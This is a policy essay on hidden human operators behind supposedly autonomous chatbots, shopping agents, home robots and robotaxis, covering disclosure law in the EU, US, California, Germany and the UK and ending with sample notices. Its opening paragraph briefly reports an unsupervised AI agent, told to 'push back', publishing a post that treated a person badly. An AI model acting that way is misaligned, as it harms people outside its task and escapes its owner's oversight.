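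The second version is closer to Matthias's gap, since the owner may not have foreseen this particular post. But the owner could have foreseen that an unsupervised agent with instructions to "push back" might treat somebody badly, and could have read its posts before they went out. In either version, the owner is at least partly answerable. Shambaugh could ask for the agent to be shut down, but he could not name the owner in a complaint because the owner remained anonymous.

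## What should be disclosed, to whom, and what does the law require?

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows researchers to hide an operator from participants if the study has significant value, no honest method would work, and the researchers do not expect the deception to cause pain or severe distress. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably at the end of each person's session, and let participants withdraw their data. US rules for federally funded research let a review board waive part of informed consent, but only if the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably be done without the waiver.

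These conditions do not remove every problem, particularly with children. *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots* (Kory Westlund and Breazeal, 2015) discusses two situations that arose in robot studies, children telling secrets to robots and deception about a robot's agency. If an adult is operating the robot, a child who tells it a secret has told an adult. A debriefing can explain this but cannot undo the disclosure. If the child says that someone is hurting them, the operator may have to tell others, even though the child never knew a person was listening.

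Few commercial products have equivalent safeguards. Most companies can launch a chatbot or a home robot without asking an independent board whether they may conceal its operators. Presto's drive-through customers left without a debriefing. EU law lets people ask a company to erase their data in some circumstances, but someone who doesn't know that a worker saw their address has little reason to ask.

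Most products would also fail the condition that no honest method would work. A shopping app can place the same order whether or not the customer knows that a worker is typing it in. It counts in a company's favour that customers get a service they wanted, but the company could usually provide that service openly.

### How harshly people judge a robot's hidden abilities

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people to each judge one of three short stories about a deceptive robot. Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100.

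| What the robot did | Average approval | Average deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly recorded people while working as a housekeeper in a rental home | −74.6 | 78.3 |
| Claimed to be in pain while moving a heavy object | −39.3 | 60.4 |
| Told a woman that her dead husband was still alive | 22.7 | 62.4 |

The first robot had a hidden ability, and the second appeared to have one it lacked. A robot with a concealed operator can mislead people in both ways, because they don't know that a stranger can see and hear through it, and it seems to hold a conversation by itself, which it may be unable to do.

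The results support telling people about the stranger more strongly than telling them about the robot's limits. But each kind of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories differed in other ways. People may have objected to the secret recording because it invaded someone's privacy, and they might have objected much less to a hidden worker who saw only a burger order.

Many participants also blamed people for the deception. Of the 161 who read about the recording, 111 said that the home's owner or manager had been deceptive, and only 32 thought that nobody except the robot had. In that story, the owner had an obvious use for the recordings. Customers who learn that a company has hidden operators will probably blame the company as well as the machine.

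### The EU's duty to announce an AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act mainly addresses the opposite mistake, in which people take a machine for a person. Companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people must design them so that users know by their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for this requirement.

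Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require a company to disclose that its supposed AI is a person. The Act defines an AI system as machine-based, so the duty to tell people they are interacting with one does not cover a worker typing replies in a call centre. The article's other duties concern synthetic content, deepfakes, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data.

Many services combine AI with human operators, and the required AI notice could reinforce customers' false belief that no person is involved. The telecommunications company in Gnewuch's experiment introduced its chat service as an automated chatbot, although employees often stepped in. A similar greeting today would probably satisfy the duty to disclose an AI, but customers would not know that an employee might be reading their messages.

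California's 2019 law on bots has the same gap. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an online account where all or nearly all of the actions are not the result of a person, so it doesn't cover a person pretending to be a bot.

### Misleading customers and investors

General consumer law can cover what these rules leave out. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits companies from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, including how it is provided, if the deception is likely to change a consumer's decision. Omitting important information can also break the law. A company that calls a service fully automated when workers do the job has made a false statement, but a regulator would still have to show that the truth would matter to an average customer.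 That would be easier to show for an app that passes home addresses to contractors than for a drive-through.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. To count as deceptive, a claim or omission must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important to their choices. The FTC used this power against DoNotPay, alleging that the company had never tested whether its advertised "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer. That case concerned what the software could do, but the same test could apply to a false claim about who was doing the work.

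Investors have separate protection under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. It prohibits false statements about important facts and half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that saying nothing at all does not violate the part of the rule that covers statements. Under that part, a start-up that never mentions automation may therefore be able to stay silent about its workers. But once it advertises a 95% automation rate, it can't safely leave out workers whose role would change the meaning of that figure.

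Rule 10b-5 also requires proof that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Under Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, the SEC can pursue companies that raised money through misstatements, even if the misstatements were only careless. This could include a company that repeats a supplier's performance figures without checking how much human help was behind them.

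### Who receives the data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company must tell people why it collects their data and who will receive it, at least by category. It must also say if it intends to send the data to a recipient outside the EU. A shopping app that gives addresses to a contractor in the Philippines would have to mention both the contractor and the transfer.

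The duty is weaker if the operators are the company's own employees. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a Finnish bank, that employees who handle data on their employer's instructions do not count as recipients. A robot company could therefore argue that it need not list its staff operators. It would still have to handle the data transparently and explain why it uses it. A privacy notice that left owners thinking only software processed the video would be hard to defend.

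Privacy notices also address only part of the problem. A customer may learn from one that "service providers" receive order details, without learning that those providers place nearly every order. The customer would still not know what the software can do alone.

### California's rules for remote staff

In April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that treat remote drivers and remote assistants differently. Remote drivers do some or all of the driving in real time, while remote assistants give the car information, advice or new goals. The DMV first proposed a dedicated permit for both jobs but required it only for remote drivers in the final rules, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Assistants need an ordinary driving licence. The DMV accepts foreign licences, according to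 the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to identify their remote assistants to the agency and describe when remote driving may occur. When companies apply to deploy driverless cars, they must also submit descriptions and photographs of the screens, joysticks or other equipment their remote staff use.

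Passengers learn much less. Driverless cars must have a cabin indicator that shows when the autonomous technology is engaged. The indicator doesn't have to change when an assistant gives advice, because the technology stays engaged. Companies must also prepare an education plan for people who buy or lease an autonomous vehicle, but this requirement does not cover robotaxi passengers.

The new rules also replace reports of "disengagements", when the autonomous mode switches off for safety, with other data, including reports of "immobilizations". An immobilization is a stop in a live traffic lane after which a person has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. If an assistant's advice gets the car moving again, the stop does not count. Fewer than 64 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco outage would have met the definition, because the cars started driving again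 after the others. The agent's wrong answer about the Austin school bus would not have counted either.

California's governor signed a further law, SB 1246, on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2028. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a licence valid in California. An earlier draft set the same requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised this because the two jobs are so different.

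According to the final law's introductory findings, anyone "providing remote input" to a moving autonomous vehicle must be in the United States, to avoid delays, but the binding section applies only to remote drivers. Tesla's operators, who can drive its cars remotely, already work in Texas and California, and Waymo classes its agents in the Philippines as advisers. So the location rule probably would not have forced any of the seven companies that Markey questioned to move staff, at least as they described their operations in early 2026.

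SB 1246 may do more to prevent another backlog. It requires companies to have enough staff to respond immediately to every request for support, except when a wider telecommunications failure prevents it. They must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at once. But companies will estimate that number themselves, so a company that underestimates demand during the next outage could meet its own target and still be overwhelmed.

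The DMV will publish quarterly statistics for each company, based on records of crashes, immobilizations, requests from emergency officials and similar events. These records do not include routine remote assistance, so the public still won't learn the intervention rate.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

German law gives officials access to some of the information that the American companies withheld. A 2021 law requires each driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely approve manoeuvres or switch off the driving system. The vehicle's owner must store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, and the federal motor authority can ask for it. A separate regulation, in force since December 2025, permits a five-year trial of remote driving in approved areas and treats the person at the controls as the driver.

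Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A car would fail this test if a remote employee were constantly ready to brake, but would probably pass if it only sent questions to a pool of assistants, however many it sent. The Act also restricts marketing that could confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

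### No federal disclosure rule in the United States

On March 31, 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill on remote operators. The bill would set standards for the operators' location and qualifications and for transmission delays, and would require companies to report on their operations. He does not appear to have introduced it by early December.

Senator Markey had introduced another bill, the AV Safety Data Act, in January. It would require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stops and certain injuries, according to his office. Like California's reports, this data could show how often cars get stuck without showing how often people help them keep going.

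Federal regulators have focused on how the vehicles behave. In July 2026, the Department of Transportation urged developers to stop their vehicles from getting in the way of emergency crews, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was also developing safety requirements for autonomous vehicles' behaviour on the road. In September, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was still collecting comments on its updated framework for these vehicles, according to NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026). None of this work seems to have produced a rule requiring companies to disclose their remote staff.

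### How much should companies have to disclose?

People cannot consent to something they don't know about. Someone who is happy for software to process a video of their kitchen may not want a stranger to watch it. Privacy is the strongest reason to tell users about human operators, and it applies even if the operators are excellent and rarely step in.

Secrecy can also hurt honest competitors. Suppose two start-ups both have software that completes 30% of orders alone. One publishes that figure, and the other claims 95% and hides its workers. The second will find it easier to raise money, so investors end up funding the company that conceals more. That company may use the money to undercut its honest competitor, which would lower prices for customers for a while.

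Companies have a reasonable case for keeping some details secret. An intervention rate broken down by city and type of problem could help a competitor find weaknesses in a company's software. That is a reason to give the detailed figures to regulators in confidence, or to publish them some months late, but a poor reason to hide the existence of operators from users. Markey also points out that the companies routinely promote their vehicles as fully autonomous. A company that advertises autonomy should have to provide some evidence of it.

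Another objection is that disclosure will itself mislead people. A passenger who hears about "remote operators" may picture someone with a steering wheel, when the staff can only answer the car's questions. Markey accepts that remote assistants generally do not drive and may make vehicles safer. More precise wording would solve this problem, such as "Staff can advise this car but cannot steer it". The wording should not imply that advice is harmless, though, because a one-word answer from staff led a car to pass a school bus.

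Disclosure can also make a service more expensive without solving noticeably more problems, as it did in Gnewuch's experiment. For a question about a phone bill, a company could reasonably prefer one sentence of disclosure at the start to an alert every time an employee edits a reply. But some customers asked for an employee once they knew they could, so part of what the company had saved by not disclosing came from not giving these customers something they wanted.

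On balance, companies should always tell users that a person may take over from the machine and what that person can see. Exact intervention rates matter more to buyers and regulators than to users. Routine notices don't need to name individual operators, and publishing their names would expose low-paid workers to harassment.

### Who needs to know what

| Who | What they need to know | When and how |
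|---|---|---|
| User | Whether a person may step in, what that person can see, and how to refuse | Before first use, and again when someone takes over |
| Buyer or investor | How much of the work the machine completes alone, what the operators cost, and what happens if they are unavailable | Before signing, with definitions and a right to check the figures |
| Regulator | Intervention records, staffing, and results when operators are overloaded or absent | Regularly, and in detail after an incident |
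| Bystander | Whether someone is watching through the machine, and how to reach a person who can stop it | A sign or light on the machine, and a telephone number |

Someone who both buys and uses a system needs different information for each role. The owner of a home robot has to decide whether to give a remote operator access this afternoon, and estimate what the robot would be worth if its maker closed the remote service next year.

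Bystanders may have only seconds to react. In August 2025, an autonomous vehicle got stuck near an active grass fire close to Redwood City, California, and a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office. The officer needed someone who could move the car, and an average intervention rate would not have helped. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

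A home robot needs a written notice as well as a recording light, because the light cannot show who will hear the recording later. American Scientist's *Child-Robot Interaction* describes a robotic toy with a light that shows when it is recording. It also reports that in 2017 hackers were able to access two million voice recordings from another toy, CloudPets.

### Two sample notices

The figures and places in these examples are invented. An owner would see the first notice before buying a home robot, and a shorter version before each remote session:

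> **A person may operate this robot.** It can vacuum and carry laundry by itself, but it cannot reliably load a dishwasher. Last quarter, our staff operated it for 40 of every 100 chores owners requested. During a remote session, the light on the robot's head turns orange, and an employee in Texas can see and hear everything near the robot, including your visitors. We delete the video after 30 days, and we use it to train the robot only if you agree. You can refuse any session or end one by pressing the button on the robot's chest. The robot will then put down what it is holding and stop.

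A label on the robot would read, "Orange light: a person can see and hear you. Press this button to stop." Parents could explain to young children that a grown-up sometimes helps the robot. In *The wizard and I*, children who knew about the operator trusted the robot about as much as those who did not, so this explanation need not harm a child's friendship with the robot.

A shopping agent could show the second notice before a customer's first order:

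> Software places most orders, and contractors in the Philippines complete the ones it can't. Last month, they completed 12 of every 100 orders. They can see the items you want, your name and your delivery address, but not your card number. We will tell you if one of them takes over your order. You can choose "software only" in the settings. If the software then gets stuck, we will cancel the order and tell you why.

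Both notices state separately who may act and what the machine can do alone. The 12% covers only orders that the software could not finish, so if workers also check or correct other orders, the company would have to add a figure for those. The "software only" setting gives customers a real choice, which a notice alone would not. If almost every order would fail under this setting, a company could not offer it and would have to change the first sentence of its notice.
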